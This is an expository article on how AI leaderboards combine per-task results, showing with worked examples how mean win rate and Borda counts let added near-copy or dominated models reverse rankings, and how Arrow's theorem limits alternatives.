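# How adding a weaker model can reorder the stronger ones on an AI leaderboard, and what Arrow's theorem says about it

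## How pairwise wins on tasks become a ranking of models

An AI leaderboard is a public list that ranks AI models by their results on a set of tests. Language models do many kinds of work, so most of their leaderboards cover many tests, and the organisers need a rule for combining the results into a single order. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a model's leaderboard rank correlates with how widely customers adopt it.

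A leaderboard's pool is the set of models it compares at a given time. A task is one dataset or test on which every model in the pool gets a score. The invented example in the table below shows the percentage of correct answers for a pool of three models on five tasks.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 71 | 90 | 40 | 35 |
| B | 78 | 69 | 88 | 62 | 60 |
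| C | 75 | 66 | 86 | 58 | 55 |

The most familiar rule ranks models by their average score. B averages 71.4, C 68.0 and A 63.2, so the order is B, C, A. Model A does badly because it trails B by 22 points on Task 4 and 25 on Task 5, and its narrow wins on the other tasks don't make up for that.

Mean win rate ignores the size of the gaps. For two models x and y, let w(x, y) be the share of tasks on which x beats y. A beats B on Tasks 1, 2 and 3, so w(A, B) = 3/5 and w(B, A) = 2/5. The mean win rate of x is the average of these shares over the other models in the pool:

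W(x) = [sum of w(x, y) over every model y other than x] / (n − 1)

where n is the number of models in the pool. A beats B on three tasks out of five and C on the same three, which gives W(A) = (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6. B beats A on two tasks and C on all five, so W(B) = (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. C beats A on two tasks and never beats B, so W(C) = 0.2. The order is now B, A, C.

Averaging over opponents first or over tasks first gives the same result if no scores are missing. Missing scores can distort the result. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three tasks. Its mean is 0.6, below that of a rival with 0.8 on every task, but if the third score is not reported, its mean rises to 0.9 and it overtakes the rival.

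Pairwise majority places x above y if x beats y on more tasks than y beats x. In this table, A beats both B and C by three tasks to two, and B beats C by five to zero, so the order is A, B, C. This rule treats a three-to-two win the same as a five-to-zero win, whereas the mean win rate counts them as 0.6 and 1. The majority results are consistent here, but other scores can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and then the rule gives no ranking.

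| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | B (71.4) | C (68.0) | A (63.2) |
| Mean win rate | B (0.7) | A (0.6) | C (0.2) |
| Pairwise majority | A | B | C |

Such disagreements also occur in real evaluations. Peyrard and colleagues recomputed 296 evaluations of language systems, and in about 30% of them the choice of rule changed which systems came out best. Their work is listed in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

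### Tasks as voters, models as candidates

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a benchmark to an election in which the models are the candidates and the tasks are the voters. Each task's ballot is its ranking of the models from best to worst. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) had made the same comparison in *Vote'n'Rank*. It lets benchmark designers draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual rankings into a collective one, whose best-known result is Arrow's impossibility theorem. Zhang and Hardt also use it to divide benchmarks into cardinal ones, which combine numerical scores, for example by averaging them, and ordinal ones, which combine only the order of the models on each task, as mean win rate and pairwise majority do.

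Unlike in a real election, the benchmark's designer picks the voters and decides what counts as one voter. Suppose two models each win two of four datasets. If the designer merges the first two datasets into a single task, the draw becomes a lead of two tasks to one. Perlitz and colleagues use this kind of merging as an example of how sensitive rankings can be.

Mean win rate is closely related to a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point on each ballot for every candidate ranked below it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the name to Jean-Charles de Borda, who introduced or reintroduced the rule in the 18th century. When each task is a ballot ranking n models, the best model on a task gets n − 1 points and the worst gets none. In the example, A gets 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0 points, for a total of 6. B gets 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, for a total of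 7, and C gets 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, for a total of 2.

These totals are the mean win rates multiplied by ten. The reason is that a Borda point is simply a win over one model on one task. If there are m tasks, x beats y on m × w(x, y) of them, and adding up over all opponents gives

Borda(x) = m × [sum of w(x, y) over every y other than x] = m × (n − 1) × W(x)

The factor m × (n − 1) is the same for every model in the pool (here 5 × 2 = 10), so without ties, the Borda count and mean win rate always rank the models identically. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, note this equivalence and mention that MTEB, a benchmark for systems that turn text into numerical representations, uses Borda scores directly.

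W(x) is also the probability that, on a randomly drawn task, x beats an opponent drawn at random from the rest of the pool.

Benchmarks treat ties differently. Perlitz and colleagues define mean win rate so that a tie is a win for neither model. Gordienko and colleagues, in their paper on rigging benchmarks, count it as a win for both. Prolific, a company that runs a leaderboard of human preferences, awards half a point. *Model Rankings*, from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, leaves ties out of its win rates.

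The convention for counting ties can decide which model comes first. Take three models X, Y and Z and two tasks. On one task Y wins, and X and Z tie for second. On the other, X and Z tie for first and Y is last. If a tie counts as a win for neither model, Y has a mean win rate of 1/2 and X has 1/4. If a tie counts as a win for both, X rises to 3/4, overtaking Y, still at 1/2. If a tie counts as half a win, X and Y are level. The Borda count matches mean win rate in such cases only if it gives the same credit for a tie. A benchmark that breaks ties by a fixed rule before assigning Borda points, but computes win rates from the raw scores, may produce two different rankings.

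### Why designers chose relative measures

Mean win rate measures how a model compares with the rest of the pool, so a model can perform poorly and still score high if the others perform worse. Designers still had good reasons to use it. The clearest case is HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a benchmark that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released in November 2022.

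*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) describes HELM's original design, in which 30 models were run on 42 "scenarios", HELM's word for tasks. Sixteen of these formed the core. Previous work had tested the average model on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no dataset in common. HELM raised that average to 96%. For the first time, there was a nearly complete table of scores for the 30 models under the same conditions, and the question became how to summarise it.

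The difficulty was that the columns held different quantities. HELM scores BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, by exact match with the right answer. It scores NaturalQuestions by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and the news summaries of CNN/DailyMail by ROUGE-2, which measures how many pairs of consecutive words a summary shares with a reference text. Typical values also differ widely. Liang and colleagues plot ROUGE-2 scores for the news summaries on an axis that runs to about 0.15, and exact-match scores for film reviews on one that runs to 1. In a plain average, a model that doubled its summarisation score from 0.07 to 0.14 would gain less than one that went from 0.80 to 0.90 on film reviews.

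In the invented table, changing the scale of some tasks can change the ranking by average score. If the organisers record Tasks 4 and 5 as fractions instead of percentages, so that A's 40 becomes 0.40, the averages become 48.35 for A, 47.24 for B and 45.63 for C. The order changes from B, C, A to A, B, C, although no model has answered any question differently. The mean win rates stay the same because the order of the models on each task has not changed.

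HELM's original leaderboard therefore reported the fraction of comparisons with other models that a model won across the 16 core tasks. A model with the highest score on every task would get 1.0. A model at 0.5 has an even chance of beating a random opponent on a random task. The accuracy chart lists 28 models, so each takes part in up to 27 × 16 = 432 comparisons. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of its comparisons, and Yandex's YaLM won less than 25%.

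A year later, Liang, Mai and colleagues kept mean win rate in *HELM Lite*, a smaller version of the benchmark. They grant that an average is easy to understand and meaningful on its own, but call averaging different metrics "dubious semantically". Mean win rate avoids that problem, but they note that it can't be interpreted in isolation because it depends on the full set of models in the comparison. HELM has since moved towards average scores, and the project is in maintenance mode from June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* documentation.

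Rofin and colleagues also point out that some criteria, such as accuracy and computational efficiency, have no common unit, so adding them up requires deciding how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. They also question whether a strong result on one task should make up for a weak one elsewhere, as it does in an average. Ordinal rules avoid having to convert between units, but they discard information. The Borda count, they note, treats the step from first to second place the same as the step from second to third. In the example, A's lead of two percentage points over B on Task 1 is worth one Borda point, and so is C's lead of 18 percentage points over A on Task 4. Whether this is a defect depends on how much one trusts a percentage point to mean the same thing on both tasks.

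Human evaluation gives a separate reason to use relative measures. Perlitz and colleagues note that preferences are often easier to collect than absolute scores. A person who sees two answers side by side can usually pick the better one without deciding what distinguishes a 6 from a 7. Leaderboards that rely on such choices start from wins and losses, so they have no absolute scores to average. Perlitz and colleagues also point out that this reason does not apply to HELM. HELM has a score for every example and converts scores into wins only to put its tasks on a common scale.

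### Dominated models and rank reversals

A model is dominated if one other model in the pool outscores it on every task. In the example, B dominates C. A model that finishes second on every task, but behind different winners, is not dominated because no single model beats it every time. A is not dominated either, although it has the lowest average, because it beats both B and C on three tasks. A dominated model can still beat other models on some tasks, as C beats A on Tasks 4 and 5.

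A rank reversal is a change in the order of two models that results only from adding or removing a third, while the tasks, the ranking rule and the two models' scores stay fixed. It is not a rank reversal if A and B trade places because a developer submits an improved version of A or the organisers add a sixth task. *Beyond Arrow*, by Gordienko and colleagues, uses the term "stability" for the requirement that adding or removing a model should not flip the order of two others.

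A new model can change the ranks and scores on a leaderboard without causing a reversal. If a model D joins the example and beats A, B and C on all five tasks, it takes first place and the other three each move down one. Their mean win rates also fall, from 0.70 to 0.47 for B, from 0.60 to 0.40 for A and from 0.20 to 0.13 for C, because each now has an opponent it never beats. But B is still above A, and A is still above C. A reversal has occurred only if the original models are in a different order after the newcomer is removed from the new list.

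Without C in the original table, A leads B by a mean win rate of 0.6 to 0.4. Including C, which loses to B on every task, puts B ahead of A by 0.7 to 0.6, even though the scores of A and B haven't changed.

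## When an added model reverses the order of two others

In the five-task table, adding the dominated model C put B ahead of A. Perlitz and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Here A and B are different models. A scores 10 on each of three tasks, and B scores 12, 12 and 8. The added model, Z, scores 9 on every task, so A dominates it.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
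| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Z | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Before Z joins, B beats A on two of the three tasks, so B's mean win rate is 2/3 and A's is 1/3. B also has the higher average score, 10.7 against 10. After Z joins, each model faces two opponents per task. B beats both on Tasks 1 and 2 and neither on Task 3, so its win rates are 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 2/3. A beats only Z on Tasks 1 and 2 but beats both opponents on Task 3, so its win rates are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, also with a mean of 2/3. A and B are now tied, even though the added model is worse than A on every task.

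A second model of this kind, with 8.5 on every task for example, breaks the tie in A's favour.

| Pool | Mean win rate of A | Mean win rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A, B and Z | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A, B, Z and a second such model | 7/9 | 6/9 |

A now ranks first, although it still loses to B on two of the three tasks. The change comes entirely from Task 3, where the added models finish below A but above B, so A gains wins and B gains none. On Tasks 1 and 2, A and B both beat the added models and gain the same number of wins.

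### The condition for a reversal

The same accounting works for a pool of any size, and the results below follow from the definition of mean win rate alone. Suppose a pool has n models and B leads A by a gap of D = W(B) − W(A). B's total lead, meaning its lead in summed win shares before they are divided by n − 1, is (n − 1) × D.

Now add k copies of Z, meaning k models with the same results as Z against A and B. Each copy adds w(A, Z) to A's sum and w(B, Z) to B's sum. Both models now have n − 1 + k opponents, so the new difference is

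W(A) − W(B) = [k × (w(A, Z) − w(B, Z)) − (n − 1) × D] / (n − 1 + k)

The denominator is positive, so A moves ahead of B exactly when

k × (w(A, Z) − w(B, Z)) > (n − 1) × D

If the two sides are equal, A and B tie. In the example, n is 2 and D is 1/3, so B's total lead is 1/3. A beats Z on all three tasks and B beats Z on two of them, a difference of 1/3. Adding one copy of Z therefore makes A and B tie, and adding a second puts A ahead of B. If the added models differ from one another, the left side becomes the sum of the differences for each model.

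Voting theory has long had an equivalent of this formula. *The Borda dictionary* (Saari, 1990) shows that when a candidate is added, each other candidate's new Borda tally is its old tally plus its head-to-head result against the added candidate. Saari suspects that Borda already knew, for three candidates, that a Borda tally is a sum of head-to-head results.

Without ties, only the tasks on which Z finishes between A and B affect the difference w(A, Z) − w(B, Z). If Z finishes above both on a task, neither gains a win, and if it finishes below both, each gains one. The difference is therefore the share of tasks with the order A, Z, B minus the share with the order B, Z, A.

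A model that is worse than both A and B on every task, or better than both on every task, therefore can't change their order, no matter how many copies are added. An added model Z can move A above B only if Z beats B on at least one task.

In the five-task table, C reversed the order of A and B because it fell between them on Tasks 4 and 5, where it scored 58 and 55. A weaker C that scored only 35 and 30 on those tasks would have finished below both models on all five, and A would have stayed ahead of B, at 0.8 to 0.7.

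One addition also matters less in a larger pool if the gap D stays the same. The difference w(A, Z) − w(B, Z) can't exceed 1, so a single newcomer can never overturn a gap of 1/(n − 1) or more, which is about 0.037 in a pool of 28 models. Several newcomers together can overturn a larger gap. If five newcomers each score below A but above B on half the tasks, and never below B but above A, they overturn any gap below 0.093.

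A large pool doesn't prevent a reversal by itself, though. If the organisers add many very weak models that lose to both A and B everywhere, the gap D shrinks by the same factor that n − 1 grows, so B's total lead doesn't change. The same Z that could reverse the order before still can.

Removing a model can also reverse the order of two others. If B leads A by D in a pool of n models that includes Z, removing Z puts A ahead exactly when w(B, Z) − w(A, Z) exceeds (n − 1) × D.

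Predicting how a removal will affect a leaderboard requires the head-to-head results as well as the mean win rates. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026), which studies methods that eliminate low scorers and recount, gives an example with two elections between x, y and z. Scores are wins minus losses, and x and y tie on 2 points in both elections. In the first, x beats z by 1 and y beats z by 3. In the second, x beats z by 3 and y beats z by 1. Removing z leaves x ahead in the first election and y ahead in the second.

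### Near-copies and the two-thirds threshold

A near-copy of A is a dominated model that ranks directly below A on every task. No other kind of added model helps A more against B. An added model helps A against B only on tasks where it ranks below A and above B, and a near-copy does this on every task where A beats B. On tasks where B beats A, the near-copy ranks below both, so it gives B no advantage.

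Take a pool of just A and B, and let p be the share of tasks on which B beats A. B's lead is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. A beats its near-copy on every task, while B beats it on the same share p on which it beats A. Each near-copy therefore moves the total by 1 − p in A's favour. With k near-copies, A is ahead when k × (1 − p) > 2p − 1, which rearranges to

p < (k + 1)/(k + 2)

| Near-copies of A | A overtakes B if B beats A on less than |
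|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% of tasks |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 8 | 90% |
| 18 | 95% |

Adding one near-copy therefore reverses B's lead if B wins less than two thirds of the tasks. In the example of Perlitz and colleagues, B wins exactly two thirds, so the first newcomer only produces a tie.

The two-thirds threshold holds in a pool of any size if A's win shares against the other models add up to the same total as B's, because those models then add nothing to B's total lead. A needs more near-copies if B does better than A against the other models, and fewer if B does worse.

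B's developer can respond with near-copies of B. If there are k near-copies of A and j of B, the same calculation puts A ahead exactly when

(k + 1) × (1 − p) > (j + 1) × p

The number of models in a family acts as a weight on its wins. Suppose B beats A on 60% of tasks and loses on the other 40%. Adding one near-copy of A doubles the weight on A's wins, so A leads by 0.8 (2 × 0.4) to 0.6. If B's developer then adds one near-copy of B, B leads again by 1.2 to 0.8. The weights cancel out when families are the same size, but a developer who submits a single model is at a disadvantage against one who submits several.

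The near-copy has to be slightly worse than A, because an exact duplicate would tie with A on every task. If a tie counts as a win for neither model, A gains nothing from the duplicate while B gains p. If a tie counts as half a win, A gains 1/2, which is less than p whenever B beats A on most tasks. In both cases the duplicate widens B's total lead. A gets the full benefit from a duplicate only if a tie counts as a win for both models.

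This explains the method that Perlitz and colleagues describe for gaming a benchmark, which is to enter many models almost equal to one's own, each with one wrong sentence per scenario. They don't expect anyone to do this deliberately, but they still call mean win rate "unreliable and gameable" in the published version of their paper. Ordinary practice concerns them more, because developers often release one model in several sizes, trained in similar ways, and the larger versions tend to be better on all scenarios. They therefore expect reversals, and they report one between the top two models on HELM.

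The effect is stronger when the siblings perform close to A. A much weaker sibling will rank below B on some of the tasks that A wins, and on those tasks adding it doesn't help A against B. The thresholds in the table give the largest effect that k added models can have in a two-model pool. Real model families have uneven gaps between sizes, so their effect will usually be smaller.

### A complete inversion

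Adding a near-copy of one model can reverse a whole ranking, as in the following invented example. Three models, A, B and C, are compared on 13 tasks, and A′ is a near-copy of A.

| Number of tasks | Order without A′ | Order with A′ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, A′, B, C |
| 5 | B, C, A | B, C, A, A′ |
| 4 | C, A, B | C, A, A′, B |

Without A′, each model takes part in 26 comparisons, two on each task. B wins 14 of them, C 13 and A 12. With A′, each model takes part in 39 comparisons. A beats A′, its near-copy, on all 13 tasks, while C beats A′ on nine and B beats A′ on five.

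| Model | Wins without A′ (out of 26) | Wins with A′ (out of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| B | 14 | 19 |
| C | 13 | 22 |
| A | 12 | 25 |
| A′ | – | 12 |

The order of the original three models changes from B, C, A to A, C, B. A moves from last to first, although the only new information is that a slightly worse version of it exists. C also overtakes B, even though A′ is not a copy of C, because A′ ranks below C and above B on four tasks and never ranks below B and above C.

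Twelve of the 13 tasks form four blocks of three, each with the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Within a block, every model is first once, second once and last once, so all three earn 3 points. The thirteenth task, with the order B, C, A, therefore decides the ranking. When A′ joins, each block gives A 6 points, C 5 and B 4. A now leads B by eight points over the four blocks, and B regains only two on the thirteenth task, so A finishes ahead of B.

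Two balanced blocks plus the extra task (seven tasks) would be enough to completely reverse the order of A, B and C. With only one block plus the extra task, the three would tie.

The 13 tasks also contain a majority cycle, in which A beats B on eight tasks, B beats C on nine and C beats A on nine. An inversion can occur without such a cycle. Suppose that, of 15 tasks, five rank the models in the order ABC, four BCA, two CAB and four CBA. B beats A on eight tasks and C on nine, and C beats A on ten. Majority comparisons and mean win rate both give the order BCA, with 17 wins out of 30 for B, 16 for C and 12 for A. After a near-copy of A joins, A has 27 wins out of 45, C has 26 and B has 25. The ranking is again reversed, and B is third even though it beats every other model on a majority of tasks.

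### What voting theory says about removing a candidate

In the 13-task example, removing the last-placed model, A′, from the four reverses the order of the other three from A, C, B to B, C, A. *The Inversion Paradox and Ranking Methods in Tournaments* (Chèze and Fieux, 2025) studies this situation for players in a tournament. Chèze and Fieux imagine that officials suspend the last-placed player for doping and discard that player's matches, which reverses the ranking of all the others. They call this the inversion paradox and trace its study in voting to Peter Fishburn and Donald Saari.

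Fishburn's *Inverted orders for monotone scoring rules* (1981) showed that removing a candidate can reverse the ranking of all those who remain, according to the summary in Kamwa and Merlin's *Scoring rules over subsets of alternatives* (2015). Kamwa and Merlin construct a case with 102 voters and four candidates. The Borda count totals are 159 for a, 156 for d, 150 for c and 147 for b. Without b, they are 116 for c, 103 for d and 87 for a. The reversal occurs under every rule that awards points by position on the ballot, including plurality, which counts only first places.

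Chèze and Fieux explain why the paradox is so widespread. They prove that it can arise under any ranking method with three properties:

- If all results agree with a single order, the method returns that order.
- Adding a balanced block, in which every player occupies every position once, does not change the ranking.
- If one set of results with a clear ranking is repeated often enough, that ranking eventually prevails over any other fixed set of results.

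The proof starts with one ballot that ranks the players from 1 to n, and adds balanced blocks of ballots built from the opposite order. With all n players present, each block gives every player the same number of wins, so the first ballot decides the ranking. Removing player n makes two ballots in each block identical, which leaves one surplus ballot per block in the opposite order. With enough blocks, the surplus ballots outweigh the first ballot and reverse the ranking of the remaining players. For example, with five players and two blocks, players 1 to 5 have 24, 23, 22, 21 and 20 wins. After player 5 is removed, players 1 to 4 have 15, 16, 17 and 18.

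The Borda count has all three properties, and so do the Massey and Colley methods, two sports rating systems that American college football has used. The result does not cover every rule, however. Under a method based on majority comparisons, removing the best or worst candidate can't reverse the order of the rest, according to *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018).

In both of these constructions, the removed candidate comes first on some ballots, candidate b on 24 of the 102 and the fifth player on two of the 11. A newcomer can also cause a reversal without any distinctive strength, as in the 13-task example, where A′ is worse than A on every task.

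*How Should We Score Athletes and Candidates* (Kondratev, Ianovski and Nesterov, 2019) starts from the requirement that a ranking stay intact when one competitor is removed. Chèze and Fieux cite its example of the 2014/15 Biathlon World Cup, whose final ranking changed four years later when officials removed an athlete for doping. The paper focuses on competitors at the extremes, such as one who loses to everyone. By the reversal condition, removing a competitor who is last on every ballot never changes the Borda order of the others, since they all lose the same number of points. A dominated model may not be last on every task, so this guarantee doesn't extend to near-copies.

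Saari identifies further limits on how removing a candidate can change a Borda ranking. A candidate who beats every other by a majority never finishes last, and one who loses to every other by a majority never finishes first. This is because the mean win rates in a pool average exactly 1/2 when there are no ties. A model that wins most tasks against each opponent has a rate above 1/2, so some other model must rank below it. A model that loses most tasks against each opponent has a rate below 1/2, so it always ranks below a model that beats all the others by a majority.

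In the 15-task example, B beats every other model by a majority and avoids last place, which goes to A′. But A no longer loses to every other model, because it beats A′, its near-copy. B would have been guaranteed a place above A only if A had lost to them all.

Saari also proves that a candidate who leads the full field under Borda can't come last in every smaller field formed by dropping one of the others. Borda is the most consistent of the rules that award points by position, in the sense that any combination of rankings across different fields that can occur under Borda can also occur under each of the others. With six candidates, most other rules allow at least 10^54 times as many combinations. Replacing Borda points with a different points table would therefore allow a wider variety of reversals.

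These theorems establish what can happen but not how often it happens. In *Paradoxes of voting*, Fishburn (1974) used randomly generated ballots to judge the practical importance of five voting paradoxes. Kamwa and Merlin calculate the probabilities for four candidates and a very large number of voters, each equally likely to hold any of the 24 possible rankings.

| Effect on the other three | Borda count | Plurality |
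|---|---|---|
| Order unchanged after dropping the last candidate | 72.0% | 51.7% |
| Order fully reversed after dropping the last candidate | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| Order unchanged after dropping the second or third candidate | 84.0% | 66.1% |

Even under the Borda count, then, removing the last candidate often changes the order of the others (in 28% of cases), but it rarely inverts the order completely. These percentages don't transfer directly to leaderboards. A benchmark may have 16 tasks, and strong models tend to do well on many of them, whereas the random voters' preferences are unrelated. Random ballots also contain no model families, and a close sibling that ranks directly below a stronger model on task after task changes a ranking by mean win rate the most.

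## What Arrow's theorem implies for benchmark rankings

Because mean win rate and the Borda count allow reversals, an organiser might look for another way of combining the tasks' orders. Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, limits what such a search can find. For a benchmark with at least three models and two tasks, no ordinal rule satisfies all five of these conditions:

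| Condition | Requirement | Benchmark example |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule gives a result for every possible combination of task orders. | It has to work even if the best model at mathematics is the worst at summarising. |
| Complete and transitive ranking | The rule compares every pair of models (ties are allowed), and the comparisons fit into one list. | If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. |
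| Weak Pareto | A model that beats another on every task ranks above it. | In the five-task table, B must rank above C. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | The order of A and B depends only on how each task orders A and B. | If C's developer retrains C while A and B keep their scores, A and B stay in the same order. |
| Non-dictatorship | No single task settles every comparison by itself. | A leaderboard with 16 tasks can't just copy the order on BoolQ. |

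Giving up one condition makes the other four compatible. Copying the order on one task violates only non-dictatorship, and declaring all models tied violates only weak Pareto. Pairwise majority fails only because its results may not form a single ranking. If the organisers exclude the tables on which that happens, they give up universal domain instead. The economist Eric Maskin (2024) observes in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that virtually every voting rule in use satisfies universal domain, weak Pareto and non-dictatorship, but very few satisfy IIA.

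### Why the conditions conflict

Zhang and Hardt prove the theorem for benchmarks using decisive sets of tasks. A set is decisive if, whenever all its tasks rank one model above another, the overall ranking does too, regardless of how the other tasks rank them. The set of all tasks is decisive by weak Pareto. The proof shows that every decisive set with two or more tasks contains a smaller decisive set. Repeating this step eventually leaves one decisive task, which is a dictator.

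The two-task case contains the main idea. Suppose the tasks order three models as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | A | B | C |
| Task 2 | C | A | B |

A ranks above B on both tasks, so it must also rank above B overall. If C does not rank above B overall, it is level with B or below it, and therefore below A. So either A ranks above C or C ranks above B (or both).

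Suppose the overall ranking puts A above C. Only Task 1 puts A above C, so the overall ranking matches Task 1 and not Task 2 on this pair. By IIA, it must do the same in every table where Task 1 puts A above C and Task 2 puts C above A, regardless of where B ranks.

Task 1 then determines the ranking of other pairs too. Suppose a new table has the order A, C, B on Task 1, while Task 2 has C first, with A and B below it in either order. A ranks above C because Task 1 prevails on that pair, and C ranks above B because both tasks agree, so A ranks above B by transitivity. This holds for either order of A and B on Task 2, so IIA implies that A ranks above B whenever it does on Task 1. Repeating the argument with other triples of models extends this to every pair, which makes Task 1 a dictator. If C had ranked above B in the original table, the same reasoning would have made Task 2 the dictator.

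With more tasks, the proof splits a decisive set into two parts. One part ranks the models A, B, C, the other ranks them C, A, B, and all tasks outside the set rank them B, C, A. The whole decisive set ranks A above B, so the overall ranking must too. If the overall ranking also puts A above C, it agrees with the first part against all the other tasks. If not, it puts C above B, which agrees with the second part against all the others. Either way, one part is decisive by itself. These three orders also made up the balanced blocks in the 13-task example.

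### The condition that mean win rate violates

Mean win rate gives every model a number for any table of scores, so it always produces a complete and transitive ranking. It satisfies weak Pareto because if A beats B on every task, A also beats every model that B beats, and so has at least one more win than B on each task. It also has no dictator. If any one task has the order A, B, C and all the others have B, C, A, then B finishes above A, contrary to the first task's order.

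IIA is the condition that fails, as two tasks show. In the table above, A has three wins, C has two and B has one. Suppose only B's results change, so that the order is A, C, B on Task 1 and C, B, A on Task 2. C now has three wins and A has two. Their overall order has changed, even though A still beats C on Task 1 and C still beats A on Task 2.

### Fixed pools and changing pools

Arrow's IIA concerns two sets of results for the same pool of models, whereas a rank reversal involves two different pools. The five-task table gave an example of each. Lowering C's scores on Tasks 4 and 5 put A ahead of B with all three models still in the pool, which violates IIA. Removing C from the pool also put A ahead of B, which is a rank reversal.

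Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, call the two requirements fixed-candidate and variable-candidate IIA. Zhang and Hardt's version of IIA covers both, because the two lists it compares may contain different models.

Arrow defined IIA for a fixed set of candidates, but he illustrated it by removing one. In his example, which Holliday and Pacuit reproduce, two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for each candidate ranked below it on each ballot, so x wins with seven points to z's five. Deleting y leaves x and z tied at four points each. Arrow considered this especially objectionable because every voter ranks y below x. Every ballot places y directly below x, so y is a near-copy of x, and x leads only when y is included.

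Zhang and Hardt's own example has the same structure. Two of three models tie with ten wins each across nine tasks. A fourth model then joins, ranking directly below one of the tied models on every task, and the tied model above it moves ahead by 19 wins to 16.

An ordinal rule that is stable when models are added or removed must also satisfy IIA, although the two requirements differ. IIA requires the rule to give the same order of A and B in any two tables for the same pool where each task orders A and B the same way in both tables, wherever the other models rank. Removing every model except A and B from two such tables leaves the same two-model table, so the rule gives the same order for both. Because removing models never changes a stable rule's order of A and B, the rule must have given that same order in the two full tables.

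So no ordinal rule can be stable in this sense and also satisfy the other four conditions. The theorem does not apply to score averages because they are not ordinal. They also use the sizes of the gaps between scores, which may differ between the two reduced tables.

Fixed-candidate IIA does not imply variable-candidate IIA. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by Task 1 when the pool has an odd number of models and by Task 2 when it has an even number. This satisfies IIA for any fixed pool, but adding one model can reverse the whole list. Holliday and Pacuit prove that, with the other conditions in place, fixed-candidate IIA gives every pool of three or more models a dictator, which may differ from pool to pool. They also prove that under variable-candidate IIA, the same task is the dictator in every pool.

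The distinction matters when a developer withdraws a model. The organisers can delete its row and keep the other win rates, or recompute the win rates without it. Deleting the row never reorders the remaining models, but their ranking still depends on a model that readers can no longer see. Recomputing removes that dependence but may reverse the order of some of them. Holliday and Pacuit call the corresponding voting procedures global and local Borda count, respectively. They prove that the two ways of handling a withdrawal always choose the same winners exactly when the voting rule satisfies variable-candidate IIA.

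Arrow's theorem alone doesn't show that a rule must ever fully reverse the order of two models, since breaking a tie between them also violates IIA. Nick Baigent proved a result in 1987 that largely settles this question. As Holliday and Pacuit explain, it implies that with four or more models, any rule that treats all tasks alike, satisfies weak Pareto and always gives a complete and transitive ranking will sometimes produce a full reversal. There will be two tables such that each task orders A and B the same way in both, but the rule places A above B in one table and B above A in the other.

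### Whether dominated models must cause reversals

Variable-candidate IIA requires that adding any model, even a strong one, leave the order of the existing models unchanged. An organiser might require this only when the added model is dominated. This weaker condition can be met for the models at the top of a leaderboard.

One way to achieve this is to rank the models in layers. The top layer contains every undominated model, and the organisers rank these using a Borda count that includes only the models in that layer. They then set that layer aside and repeat the process with the remaining models until none are left.

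Adding a dominated model can't change the top layer. The added model can't enter that layer, and it could push another model out only by dominating it. But then whatever dominates the added model would dominate the other model too, so the other model couldn't have been in the top layer. The layered rule also satisfies weak Pareto, because a model is always in a lower layer than any model that dominates it.

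In the 13-task example, mean win rate ranks the models B, C, A without the near-copy A′ and A, C, B when A′ is added. The layered rule puts B, C and A in the top layer and A′ alone in the second, so the order stays B, C, A.

The protection does not extend to every pair. Suppose a model T is best on every task, so that every other model is dominated, including any newcomer that loses to T everywhere. If dominated models may never change the order of any pair, no fourth model can affect the order of two models A and B below T. To see this, take two tables that both have T on top and agree on the order of A and B on each task. Removing every model except T, A and B leaves two identical tables, so A and B must have the same order in both full tables. The models below T are therefore subject to full IIA, and if there are at least three of them, Arrow's theorem implies that one task must decide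 their entire order.

One such rule ranks the undominated models by Borda count among themselves and all the others by their order on Task 1. Dominated models never cause a reversal under this rule, and no task dictates the whole ranking, because Task 1 has no special role in ranking the undominated models. But few organisers would want to rank most of their leaderboard by one task. A rule that treats all tasks alike can't protect every pair of models from reversals caused by dominated models.

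Even at the top of the leaderboard, the layered rule's protection is easy to get around. A near-copy is no longer dominated by the model it copies once it beats that model on a single task. Suppose A′ outscores A on one of the 13 tasks and remains directly below it on the other 12. All four models are now in the top layer, with 24 wins for A, 22 for C, 19 for B and 13 for A′. That one result completely reverses the ranking of the original three, returning them to the order A, C, B.

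This could easily happen without any intent to game the benchmark. If a sibling has a one-in-ten chance of outscoring A on each of 16 tasks, independently, it has an 81% chance of doing so at least once. A developer could also train a sibling specifically for one task.

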